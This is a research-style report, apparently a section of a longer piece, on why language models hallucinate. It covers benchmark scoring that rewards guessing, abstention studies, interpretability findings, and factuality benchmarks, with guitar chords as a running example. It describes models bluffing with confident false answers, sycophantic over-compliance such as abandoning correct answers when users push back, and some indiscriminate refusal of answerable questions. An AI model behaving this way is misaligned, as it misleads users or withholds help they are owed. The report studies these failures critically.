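The clearest sign of stored but unused knowledge came from changing a question's layout, such as writing "Q:" instead of "Question:". For 18 to 45 questions per model, the researchers found one layout that produced the right answer and another that didn't. They copied the network's internal state from the successful attempt into the failed one, about three-quarters of the way through the layers. The model then chose the right first token in 56% to 89% of cases, whereas copying the state from a different question worked at most 12% of the time. So the model had stored the fact, but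 whether it gave the right answer depended on the layout. Such cases were uncommon, which may be why Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect from rewording their questions.

Ruscio and Thompson corrected a coding error that had distorted several figures in an earlier version of this work. They repeated the tests on five newer models with up to 14 billion parameters. The same edit recovered the right first token in 47% to 85% of failures in these models. It isn't known whether competition between tokens explains mistakes in much larger models.

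### Why size still matters

Li found that accuracy on rare facts rises steadily with model size across 93 open models. This is puzzling if the strongest models have encoded almost everything.

The main reason is probably that the two tests cover different facts. Every fact in the study by Calderon and colleagues comes from the opening of a Wikipedia article, and developers probably give Wikipedia a prominent place in the training text. Even the least-viewed articles are about subjects that someone considered worth an article. Li's hardest questions include some about the research fields of computer scientists with only 10 to 50 citations. A model could encode 98% of the Wikipedia facts and still store nothing about most of these people.

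Larger models may also be better at recalling what they have stored, as the Gemma results suggest. Li's test records only whether an answer is right, so it can't distinguish better recall from more knowledge.

The 98% might be too high, because the encoding questions include about 100 words of context on average, which gives the model clues. A model that reads about a rock band from Glasgow may guess the name of a Scottish bassist without having stored it. Calderon and colleagues filtered out facts that seemed easy to guess, but they had to judge what a model had stored from its answers alone. They also tested no Claude models, and their study dates from February 2026, so it doesn't cover the models released that autumn.

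### A more common chord next door

Nobody seems to have run tests like these on chord shapes, so applying their results to chords is an inference. A model may well have stored 2x221x for F♯m7♭5 and still print 2x222x, the shape for the more common F♯m7. The two shapes are identical until the fifth character, which is 1 in the first and 2 in the second. If the "♭5" in the chord's name doesn't raise the probability of the 1 enough, the model prints the more familiar shape.

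Li mentions research on a similar effect, knowledge overshadowing, in which popular facts suppress less popular ones. Ruscio and Thompson's results are a reason for caution, though, because removing the influence of token frequency seldom brought back the right answer.

The Grok reply that gave an A major shape for A minor may be an example of a fact that was stored but not found. The reply also included the correct shape, so missing knowledge is unlikely to explain the mistake.

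The order of information in the training text could also matter. Chord charts usually print the name before the frets, so a model might be better at giving a shape for a name than at naming a shape. Thinking before answering should reduce this difference, since the model can work out the notes from either the name or the shape.

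## Why does a chatbot guess instead of saying that it does not know?

When a chatbot lacks a fact or cannot recall it, it often guesses instead of answering "I don't know". One likely reason is that most tests of AI models give higher scores to models that guess. Studies of the activity inside models also suggest that a familiar name in the question can be enough to trigger an answer, even when the model doesn't have the particular fact.

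### What accuracy scores reward

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for any other response, so a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know". If a model has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns zero. Even a birthday picked at random scores slightly higher, on average, than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under this kind of scoring.

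They also examined ten well-known tests from popular leaderboards. Only WildBench, in which language models grade replies to real users' requests, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even there, a bluff can score higher than an admission of uncertainty, because a reply that does not help the user solve the problem should get 3 or 4 points out of 10, while a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations should get 5 or 6.

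Two OpenAI models show what accuracy leaves out. Kalai and colleagues gave both of them SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

Judged by accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini, although it gave more than three times as many false answers. When the researchers told both models to always make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's earlier score was lower because it had abstained, rather than because of a lack of knowledge.

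Kalai and colleagues argue that developers use such scores to make decisions throughout their work, such as which training data and algorithms to use, and so end up selecting models that guess. This is plausible, but their paper does not show that any particular model guesses because its developer sought a high leaderboard ranking. GPT-5-mini also shows that a company can release a model that abstains on most hard questions, even though abstaining lowers its accuracy score.

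### The price of a wrong answer

A penalty for errors changes the arithmetic. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. A guess with probability p of being right then earns, on average:

```
p − (1 − p) × L
```

This is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L).

| Penalty L | Guess only if the chance of being right is above | Average score for a guess with a 60% chance |
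|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

A model with a 60% chance of getting F♯m7♭5 right should therefore answer if the penalty for an error is 1 and abstain if it is 3. The right penalty depends on how much harm an error would do. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up meaning for an acronym, which does little damage, with a made-up capacity limit for an elevator.

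Any penalty above about 0.08 points for a wrong answer would have moved GPT-5-mini ahead of the other OpenAI model. At a penalty of 1 point, both models score below zero, so either would have done better by never answering.

Exams for people have long included penalties for wrong answers. Developers of AI tests usually apply such penalties only when marking and don't mention them in the question, so the model can't adjust to them. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. In most of their experiments, the rule was a reward for abstaining. If "I don't know" earns 75% of the credit for a right answer, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. The threshold is the same when a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and "I don't know" earns 0.

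### Answering twice

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether scoring rules discourage a simple way of reducing false answers. In February 2026, they gave the SimpleQA questions to four frontier models. Each model answered every question twice, independently, and judged whether its two answers agreed. It kept the first answer if they agreed and otherwise abstained.

The table shows each model's average score per question without the check and with it.

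| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Penalty of 1, no rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy and raised every score that included a penalty. The difference between the first two columns is the share of wrong answers. For GPT-5, this share fell from 44% to 14%, while accuracy fell by only 7 percentage points. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected a change that removed two-thirds of the model's wrong answers.

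Stating the rule helped even without the check, and the models abstained more as the penalty rose. But they didn't abstain nearly enough. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check.

The check also appeared to improve accuracy slightly when the question included no penalty for errors, but we can learn little about abstention from that gain. The instructions in that case forbade abstaining, so the researchers changed the procedure and had the model choose the better of its two answers.

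For chords, comparing two answers would catch only the guesses that vary. If a model regularly confuses F♯m7♭5 with F♯m7, it would answer a request for F♯m7♭5 with 2x222x, the F♯m7 shape, both times and pass. The check could also reject correct answers. A model that gave x32010 for C major and then x3555x would be right both times, but it would abstain unless it recognised that the two shapes contain the same notes. Nobody seems to have tried the check on chord shapes.

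### Telling a model the rules

An open rubric can only help if a model adjusts its answers to the stated rule, and the evidence on this is mixed.

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Wang, Zhou and colleagues told ten models how many points they would lose per error, up to 100. At the highest penalty, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% likely to be right. The models kept answering nearly everything, including questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge. Also telling them to use their own confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. On that exam, with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's decisions were consistent with its stated confidence only 26% of the time.

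Wang and colleagues conclude that models often have useful information about their own uncertainty but fail to act on it. Their results only partly support this. When the researchers themselves applied the scoring rule to each model's stated confidence, every model's exam score improved, but all ten scores stayed below zero. The stated confidence was far too high. Gemini 3 Flash's averaged 89% and differed from its actual accuracy by about 50 percentage points. As *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out, a scoring rule provides an incentive but does not ensure that a model can accurately estimate its chance of being right.

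It is unclear why the four models that Kalai and colleagues tested responded to the rule when these ten did not. The two studies used different models and questions. Most of Wang and colleagues' models were smaller or faster versions, and the hardest questions in their study required expert reasoning as well as facts.

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested the open rubric, in Kalai and colleagues' wording, on four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three stages of post-training. With a stated threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of the questions on average. After Moon added a line that restricted the reply to an answer or "I abstain", they abstained on 91%.

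The threshold itself hardly mattered. With the extra line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. Without the line, the models abstained slightly less at the higher threshold, when they should have abstained more. In another test, Moon showed the models one of their own answers and told them how likely it was to be correct. They still barely took the threshold into account when deciding whether to give that answer.

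With the extra line, the models also abstained far too often, answering only 7% of the questions at a threshold of 50%. Moon compared this with a separate filter that used each model's own estimate of whether its answer was true, corrected using marked answers. The filter let through 46% of the answers, and 71% of those were right. A model that often declines to answer is therefore not necessarily basing that on how likely it is to be right.

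Training didn't reliably solve the problem either. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B, one of the four models, to follow stated thresholds. It then answered about 1% of the questions at a threshold of 75%, but at least 93% when Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question. In three families of models, larger versions responded more to the threshold in the test that gave them their chances, so these results may not apply to the frontier models of late 2026.

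### A familiar name with no fact behind it

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) partly explains how a model comes to answer or decline. The company's researchers looked for features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its smaller models. A feature is a pattern of activity inside the network that corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as "Texas" or "known name". The researchers can strengthen or suppress a feature and see how the answer changes.

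This model declines to answer by default. Features that lead to a reply such as "I don't have enough information" are active for questions in general. If the question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known names suppress these default features, and the model answers. Michael Batkin is a name the model does not recognise, so the default features stay active and the model declines to name a sport.

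The researchers tested this account by switching on the "known answer" features while the model processed the question about Batkin. The model then answered quite consistently that Batkin plays chess.

Post-training apparently creates the model's default of saying that it does not know. When the researchers left out the chat format and had the model continue the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". Post-training only partly overrides this tendency to guess.

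The mechanism goes wrong when the model recognizes a name but lacks the requested fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. Features for known names were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them, the features for declining to answer became stronger. When asked for a paper by a less famous researcher, the model replied that it couldn't confidently name one.

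This evidence is detailed, but it covers only a few questions put to one model, and newer models may handle such questions differently. Anthropic acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. Some experiments also did not fit the account. For example, switching on the features for unknown names was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan.

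A well-known chord or song could have the same effect as Karpathy's name, though this is an inference. Metallica's "Blackened" is famous, so a model may recognise the title, suppress its default and start writing a tab even if it has no record of the notes. The name F♯m7♭5 is familiar to anyone who has read about jazz harmony, and recognising it is much easier than recalling the fingering. Anthropic's examples involved people, and nobody seems to have looked for such features with chords.

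### Neurons that predict false answers

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for the source of false answers in individual neurons, the small processing units that make up the network. They asked six open models each trivia question ten times. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered incorrectly without declining.

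They then measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output while the model produced the answer itself, leaving out surrounding words such as "The answer is". They trained a classifier on these measurements to predict whether an answer was false. A penalty in the training made the classifier rely on as few neurons as possible. The researchers called the neurons whose activity the classifier used as a sign of a false answer H-Neurons. H-Neurons made up at most 0.035% of the neurons in any of the six models.

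On new trivia questions, the classifier was right 70% to 84% of the time, depending on the model. Guessing would be right half the time, and classifiers based on the same number of randomly chosen neurons reached 56% to 68%. The classifier often worked on questions about things that don't exist, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap". On those questions, it was right 97% of the time for Llama 3.3 70B, but only 43% for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, which is worse than guessing.

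Gao and colleagues also multiplied the activity of these neurons by factors from 0 to 3. As they increased it, the models generally became more willing to:

- accept a false premise, such as the idea that cats have feathers;
- repeat false information supplied in the prompt;
- abandon a correct answer when the user expressed doubt;
- follow harmful instructions.

The researchers conclude that the neurons are involved in over-compliance, a general tendency to give users what they ask for, and that inventing an answer is one form of it. However, compliance sometimes fell as the neurons' activity rose. The researchers also warn that simply turning the neurons down is not enough, because a developer has to keep the model useful.

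The same neurons predicted false answers in the pretrained models, and post-training changed these neurons relatively little. This suggests that the tendency begins in pretraining, as one would expect from Kalai and colleagues' theorems.

In September 2026, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues checked these claims in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, using Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of the same model. They repeated the search for neurons on three sets of questions, covering trivia, biomedicine and web searches, and compared the neurons they found with each set.

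The neurons again predicted false answers. In Gemma, a classifier using eight neurons gave a false biomedical answer a higher risk than a correct one in about 97% of comparisons (chance is 50%). For the web questions, the figure was only 63%.

The selected neurons were much less special than their name suggests. Of the 22 the researchers examined in Gemma, 19 behaved very similarly to at least one neuron that the classifier had not selected, with a correlation above 0.7. A classifier limited to a few neurons picks more or less arbitrarily among those that carry the same information. Repeating the search on resampled data produced noticeably different selections. The trivia and biomedical searches had four neurons in common, and no neuron appeared in all three searches.

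Cavus and colleagues also switched the neurons off. This lowered Gemma's accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2% and the medical model's accuracy on biomedical questions from 48.6% to 47.7%. Both changes were statistically significant, so they regard them as confirmation that the neurons affect the answers. But it is odd that switching off the supposed source of false answers lowered accuracy. The marking counted refusals as wrong, so the models may have declined to answer more often or made more mistakes. The study didn't test over-compliance, and both models belong to one small family.

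Together, the two studies give good evidence that a model's internal activity contains signs that an answer is false, but much weaker evidence that a few particular neurons cause false answers.

### Why the wrong answer sounds sure

A model with such an internal warning may still write in a confident tone, because it learns tone in much the same way as grammar. People who write guitar lessons usually state that C major is x32010, without adding "probably", so a plain statement is the most likely wording whether or not the model has the right numbers. The notation makes this worse because its six characters can't express doubt.

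How sure a chatbot sounds is partly a matter of style, and the best evidence for this comes from comparing languages. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, gave three models the same 7,494 multiple-choice questions in five languages and prompted them to say how sure they were. GPT-4o was about equally accurate in Japanese (77%) and Mandarin (76%) in a separate test. Yet 59% of its expressions of certainty in Japanese were weak, such as "I think", while 80% of its expressions in Mandarin were strong. Human speakers of the two languages differ in a similar way.

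GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it sounded sure, but 11% of its strongly worded answers in English were still wrong. Llama 3.1 8B was about equally accurate however certain it sounded, and 49% of its strongly worded answers across the five languages were wrong. These 2024 models expressed certainty only because the prompt required it. Rathi and colleagues note that models seldom do so otherwise.

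Post-training may add to the problem. According to earlier research that Rathi and colleagues cite, people who compare answers tend to prefer the more certain ones, and developers use such preferences to train models.

Not all chatbots are overconfident, however. In a trivia experiment reported in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, ChatGPT and Gemini overestimated their performance, but Claude Sonnet underestimated its own.

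### How people judge confident and long answers

People who can't check an answer have to rely on how it reads. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues studied this with 301 participants in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). The participants saw questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Most could not easily judge the answers from their own knowledge because the questions were hard. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o.

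When participants read the models' ordinary explanations, they overestimated how often the answers were correct. They were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than a calculation based on the models' internal probabilities, so those probabilities contained some information about reliability that was missing from the explanations.

The choice of questions may explain some of the overestimation. The researchers deliberately included many that the models were unsure about, and the models got only 50% to 63% of the selected questions right. Participants who expected a chatbot's usual performance would have guessed too high.

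That can't explain the second experiment, in which Steyvers and colleagues varied the length and wording of the explanations. Participants were more confident in answers with longer explanations, even though those answers were no more accurate. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, for example by opening with doubt when that confidence was low, participants were better at judging whether the answers were correct.

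Plain wording can be more persuasive than emphatic wording. Rathi and colleagues ran an experiment in which bilingual participants saw hard geography questions with the beginning of a model's reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the model or look up the answer. Participants relied less on hedged replies, although they were more willing to overlook a hedge in Japanese than in English. Rathi and colleagues also report that people rely more on replies without any expression of certainty than on strongly worded ones. A chatbot that prints x32000 for C major without comment may therefore be more convincing than one that says it is absolutely sure.

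An AI system's explicit statement of certainty seems to have a modest effect on people's confidence in their own decisions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which about 200 participants were more confident when the system's certainty was high, but only by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. There was no detectable difference in their confidence whether the system explained its uncertainty, explained its verdict or gave no explanation.

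A study by Kim and colleagues, cited in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), found that explanations increase people's reliance on both right and wrong answers from a chatbot. People were less likely to rely on wrong answers when they saw sources or inconsistencies. An inconsistency is harder to notice with chords because a chord can have several correct shapes.

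## What do factuality benchmarks show about current models?

On hard factual questions, the leading models of autumn 2026 differ more in how they respond when they don't know the answer than in how much they know. Three of them answer between 59% and 68% of such questions correctly from memory. One of the three gives false answers to about one in nine of the questions it doesn't get right, while the other two do so for at least half. These figures come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the latest version of a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently.

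### Making and marking the questions

The first version of the *AA-Omniscience* benchmark (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative publications, aiming for short, exact answers that only an expert would know, such as a date, name or number.

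The agent also revised the questions. The question "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the agent added that the Privy Council decided the case in 2020. It removed a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because that tests knowledge of one document rather than of programming.

Jackson and colleagues tried the questions on models from many companies and used the results to keep the set difficult. Low scores are therefore partly a result of the test's design, and a model's error rate on it does not measure how often the model makes mistakes in everyday use.

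*Beyond Confidence* (2026), a study of how well models predict their own performance, includes a sample question about the year in which the philosopher Paul Redding introduced the phrase "the myth of the endogenously given". Someone could understand Redding's philosophy well and still have no way to work out the year. The models have no search engine or other tools. They are told to give only the answer, or to admit that they don't know, because that is better than a wrong answer.

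Another model then marks each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, the right answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. An answer of 25 counts as partially correct, 28.0 as incorrect, and "I'm not certain of the exact value" as not attempted.

### Why accuracy and hallucination rate can disagree

Artificial Analysis calculates three scores from these marks:

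```
accuracy            =  right / all questions
hallucination rate  =  wrong / (wrong + partially right + abstained)
net score           =  100 × (right − wrong) / all questions
```

The hallucination rate leaves out the questions that the model got right, so a rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of the model's answers are false. Suppose that one model has a hallucination rate of 59% and an invented accuracy of 60%, and another has a hallucination rate of 11% and an invented accuracy of 40%.

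| Out of 100 questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 40 |
| Not right | 40 | 60 |
| Hallucination rate | 59% | 11% |
| Wrong | About 24 | About 7 |
| Abstained or partially right | About 16 | About 53 |
| Right answers as a share of all right and wrong ones | 72% | 86% |
| Net score | 36 | 33 |

Model A answers more questions correctly, but it also gives more than three times as many wrong answers. The net scores are nearly equal because each wrong answer cancels one right answer. If each wrong answer subtracted three points instead of one, model A would score −11 and model B would score 20. Which model is better depends on how the answers are used. A guitarist who tries out every chord before teaching it loses little by using model A. Model B is the better choice for someone who prints a songbook without checking it.

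A model's hallucination rate can also rise while the model improves. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher on AA-Omniscience than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* attributes the higher rate to the model's answering more often when it is uncertain. Such a rise looks worse than it is because the rate is the share of wrong answers among only the questions the model didn't get right. If a model goes from 50 right and 18 wrong answers in 100 questions to 60 right and 20 wrong, it makes only two more false statements, but its hallucination rate rises from 36% (18 of 50) to 50% (20 of 40).

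A very low rate isn't necessarily impressive either, because a model can achieve one by declining almost every question. In September 2026, the lowest rate on the first version of the test was 1%, which Artificial Analysis measured in MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model that declined every question would have had a net score of 0, which Jackson and colleagues note would have put it fourth among the 36 models they tested in 2025.

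The net score penalizes guessing, which partly addresses the complaint by Kalai and colleagues that leaderboards reward guessing. Artificial Analysis also uses the results in its Intelligence Index, an overall ranking of models. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate makes up 5%.

These weights discourage a strong model from guessing more than they seem to. Suppose a model has 60 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 20 abstentions. If it instead answers one of the questions it abstained on, it gains about 0.04 points on the index for a right answer and loses 0.125 for a wrong one. Guessing therefore raises its expected score only when it is at least 78% sure. For a weaker model with 20 right answers, 40 wrong ones and 40 abstentions, the threshold is about 48%. On a leaderboard that counts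 only accuracy, the threshold would be zero for both models.

### Scores from 2025 to autumn 2026

When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only three models had a net score above zero. Claude Opus 4.1 led with 4.8. Grok 4 and GPT-5 were more accurate, at 39% each, but had hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. Within days, Google's Gemini 3 Pro raised the best net score to 13. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that its accuracy was 14 points higher than Grok 4's, which puts it at about 53%. Subtracting the net score from that accuracy shows that about 40% of its answers were wrong.

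By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the best net score on the same version of the test, 44, and Claude Fable 5.1 had the best accuracy, 67%. The models had therefore learned, or learned to recall, many more of the facts in ten months, and the best net score had risen faster than the best accuracy.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis updated the test to version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. The company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. Most models score lower on the new version, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

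Artificial Analysis lists the leaders for each score separately, but any two of the three scores determine the third. In the table below, "about" and "at most" mark figures calculated this way. The word in brackets is the effort setting, which controls how much a model thinks before answering.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score | Wrong answers in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | About 59% | 11% | 54 | About 5 |
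| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | About 65% | 50% | 48 | About 17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | About 69% | 46 | About 22 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | At most 49% | 4% | At most 46 | About 2 to 4 |

The 50% for Opus 5.5 comes from Artificial Analysis's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026). The limits for Gemini 4 Argon follow from its absence from the top three net scores. Google's two models make far fewer false statements than Anthropic's, but they also give fewer right answers. For every 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gives roughly nine more right answers than Carbon and roughly 17 more wrong ones.

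The newest figure is from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), in which Artificial Analysis gave OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a hallucination rate of 59% at maximum effort. If the model's accuracy was between 59% and 68%, the range of the three leaders in the table, it answered between 19 and 24 of every 100 questions wrong.

Press reports don't always distinguish between these scores. Argon has the lower hallucination rate, but Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Carbon the frontier model least likely to hallucinate. Carbon's net score of 54 is modest mainly because the questions are very hard and it declined many of them. Of the questions it answered either correctly or incorrectly, it got more than 90% right. The article nevertheless takes the score as a sign that even the best models are far from reliable.

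Developers also publish their own hallucination rates, which can be very different. On the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its launch page first gave a rate of 4.2% and later 2%, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). The same edit lowered the rate for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the models' performance. A rate of 2% for GPT-6 Astra and one of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra can hardly describe the same behaviour on the same kind of question, so such percentages mean very little without the definition of hallucination and the questions used.

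### An older test with easier questions

Kalai and colleagues used SimpleQA, an older test of the same kind. Their results from February 2026 can be converted into hallucination rates and compared with those on the first version of AA-Omniscience.

| Model | SimpleQA: accuracy | SimpleQA: hallucination rate | AA-Omniscience: accuracy | AA-Omniscience: hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | About 97% | About 53% | About 85% |
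| GPT-5 | 49% | About 86% | 39% | 81% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | About 92% | 39% | 64% |

All three models answered a smaller share of questions correctly on AA-Omniscience than on SimpleQA, but they also gave false answers to a smaller share of the questions they didn't get right. The most likely reason is that Artificial Analysis tells models that abstaining is better than being wrong, while the SimpleQA questions behind these results came with no scoring rule. The models' settings may also have differed, and models may be less certain about expert questions than about trivia. Even with the instruction, GPT-5 gave a false answer to four out of five questions that it didn't get right.

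These models are now old, so their results are useful for comparing the two tests but don't show how the models of late 2026 perform.

### Subjects, general ability and style

No model led in every subject in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). Claude Opus 4.1 did best in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science.

These scores don't show whether models are worse at narrow technical facts than at general knowledge. Artificial Analysis normalises them within each subject, so they show which model is best at law but not whether law is harder than business. The question-writing agent also looked for difficult questions in every subject. Li's test provides better evidence because it compares different kinds of fact about the same places. Models knew the names of prominent places more often than their founding years.

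General ability is a poor predictor of factual reliability. Jackson and colleagues compared net scores with the Intelligence Index, which then combined ten tests of skills such as coding, science and following instructions. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the index but not on AA-Omniscience, because they guessed too often. The older Llama 3.1 405B was weaker on general tasks but had one of the better net scores.

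Artificial Analysis measures how well a model writes separately from whether it is correct. Its AA-PersonalityBench rates 30 traits of a model's communication style without regard to whether the content is correct. In AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, judges compare how professional two documents look, and other checks determine whether each document does what the task required. A polished report with a wrong figure can therefore win the comparison on appearance but fail a check on its content.

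Short questions also don't show how many mistakes a long answer will contain. The company tests longer answers with its version of a legal benchmark by Harvey, another company. Models write legal documents, and three judges check them against the source files. If a judge finds a material hallucination, that judge gives the document no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. Each added statement is therefore another chance to fail, like each added note in a long riff.

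### Questions about things that do not exist

Asking a model about something invented tests more directly whether it recognises its own ignorance. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) uses 62,411 made-up concepts, built by recombining parts of real ones. About 36,900 are medical, scientific or legal terms, such as "entermolecule chemistry", which comes from "nuclear chemistry" and pieces of two other words. The rest are names of events, works and places, such as "Battle for Wagner". The researchers kept only phrases absent from a collection of web pages, books and papers with more than 2.3 trillion tokens.

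They then asked models whether each concept existed, what it meant, and when and where it originated. They counted any reply that didn't abstain as a hallucination, so their hallucination rate is a share of all replies, unlike the one in AA-Omniscience. The following rates are for a sample of about 1,000 invented terms.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
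| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8% | 35.0% | 2.3% | 15.8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium thinking | 2.4% | 41.0% | 30.5% | 43.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% | 85.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never said that an invented term existed when asked directly, but when asked what the terms meant, it explained more than a third of them. Jung and Gonen conclude that a model is more likely to make something up when the question assumes the concept exists. Most requests for facts make this assumption, including a request for a song's tab.

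Invented names were harder for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It accepted 29% of them as real even when the question was whether they existed.

Larger models sometimes did worse than smaller ones. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 explained 51% of the invented terms, about twice as many as the 8-billion-parameter version. Reasoning models generally did worse than models that answer directly, but GPT-OSS 20B improved with more reasoning. On questions about where a term originated, the share of invented terms it explained fell from 73% with little reasoning to 44% with a medium amount. These figures include only replies that reached a final answer, and with more reasoning the model often ran out of tokens before reaching one.

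Training on a specialist subject had mixed effects. MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma 3 4B, hallucinated 47% of the time on invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the original model. SaulLM, a legal version of Mistral 7B, hallucinated 90% of the time on invented legal terms, compared with 64% for the original model. SaulLM has presumably seen many real legal terms that resemble the invented ones.

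The rates probably include some answers that aren't false. One of the invented terms is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug that can cause skin reactions, and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so a model could explain the term sensibly even though it doesn't appear in the collection. Jung and Gonen would still count that explanation as a hallucination. This problem should affect questions about meaning more than questions about dates and places.

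Some errors also go uncounted. Jung and Gonen examined 64 replies in which models had properly abstained and found that 11 contained a false claim about something related. A chatbot could admit that it doesn't know a song and then recommend an album that doesn't exist.

To check whether results on invented concepts carry over to real ones, the researchers also asked about rare concepts, which appeared at most 15 times in the collection, and common ones, which appeared at least 500 times. Across eight models, the abstention rate on invented concepts correlated at 0.755 with the rate on rare concepts, but at only 0.322 with the rate on common ones.

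A model that bluffs about invented terms will probably also try to answer questions about obscure real ones. The correlation concerns only whether the model answered, not whether its answers about the real terms were correct. The models that were best at abstaining also tended to decline more questions about common concepts, so some of their caution was indiscriminate.

The newest commercial models in the study, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, date from 2025. Models such as Gemini 4 Argon, which rarely guess on AA-Omniscience, may well do better, but that benchmark can't confirm it because all its questions have real answers.

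### How far the results apply to chords

A riff from a little-known song is the musical detail most like an AA-Omniscience question. Its notes rarely appear in the training text, and a model can't calculate them. A model with a high hallucination rate will therefore probably invent riffs more often than one with a low rate. This is an inference, since music isn't one of the benchmark's six subject areas.

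Chord shapes are less similar, because a model that has forgotten the shape for F♯m7♭5 can still work it out, whereas it has to remember the year in which Redding coined a phrase. Artificial Analysis also tests models on HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard exam questions that its makers divided into 500 on knowledge and 500 on reasoning. A request for a chord shape could belong in either half, depending on whether the model remembers the shape or works it out.

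PhantomBench's method wouldn't work well with chord names, because recombining their parts usually produces a real chord, not the nonsense that usually results with medical terms. A♭7♯9♭13 is rare in songbooks, yet its name is enough to work out its notes: A♭, C, E♭, G♭, B and F♭. A model would be wrong to decline to spell it merely because it had never seen the name. Invented song titles would make a better test.

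Marking would also have to change, because AA-Omniscience has one reference answer per question. A marker who compared answers only with x32010 would reject x3555x, another correct C major. A fair marker would work out the notes of each shape, as Wu and colleagues did, and also count abstentions. The marker could give partial credit for a C7 without its fifth, but not for a shape that is one fret off, because a near miss isn't useful in a chord shape, though it can be in a date or a measurement.

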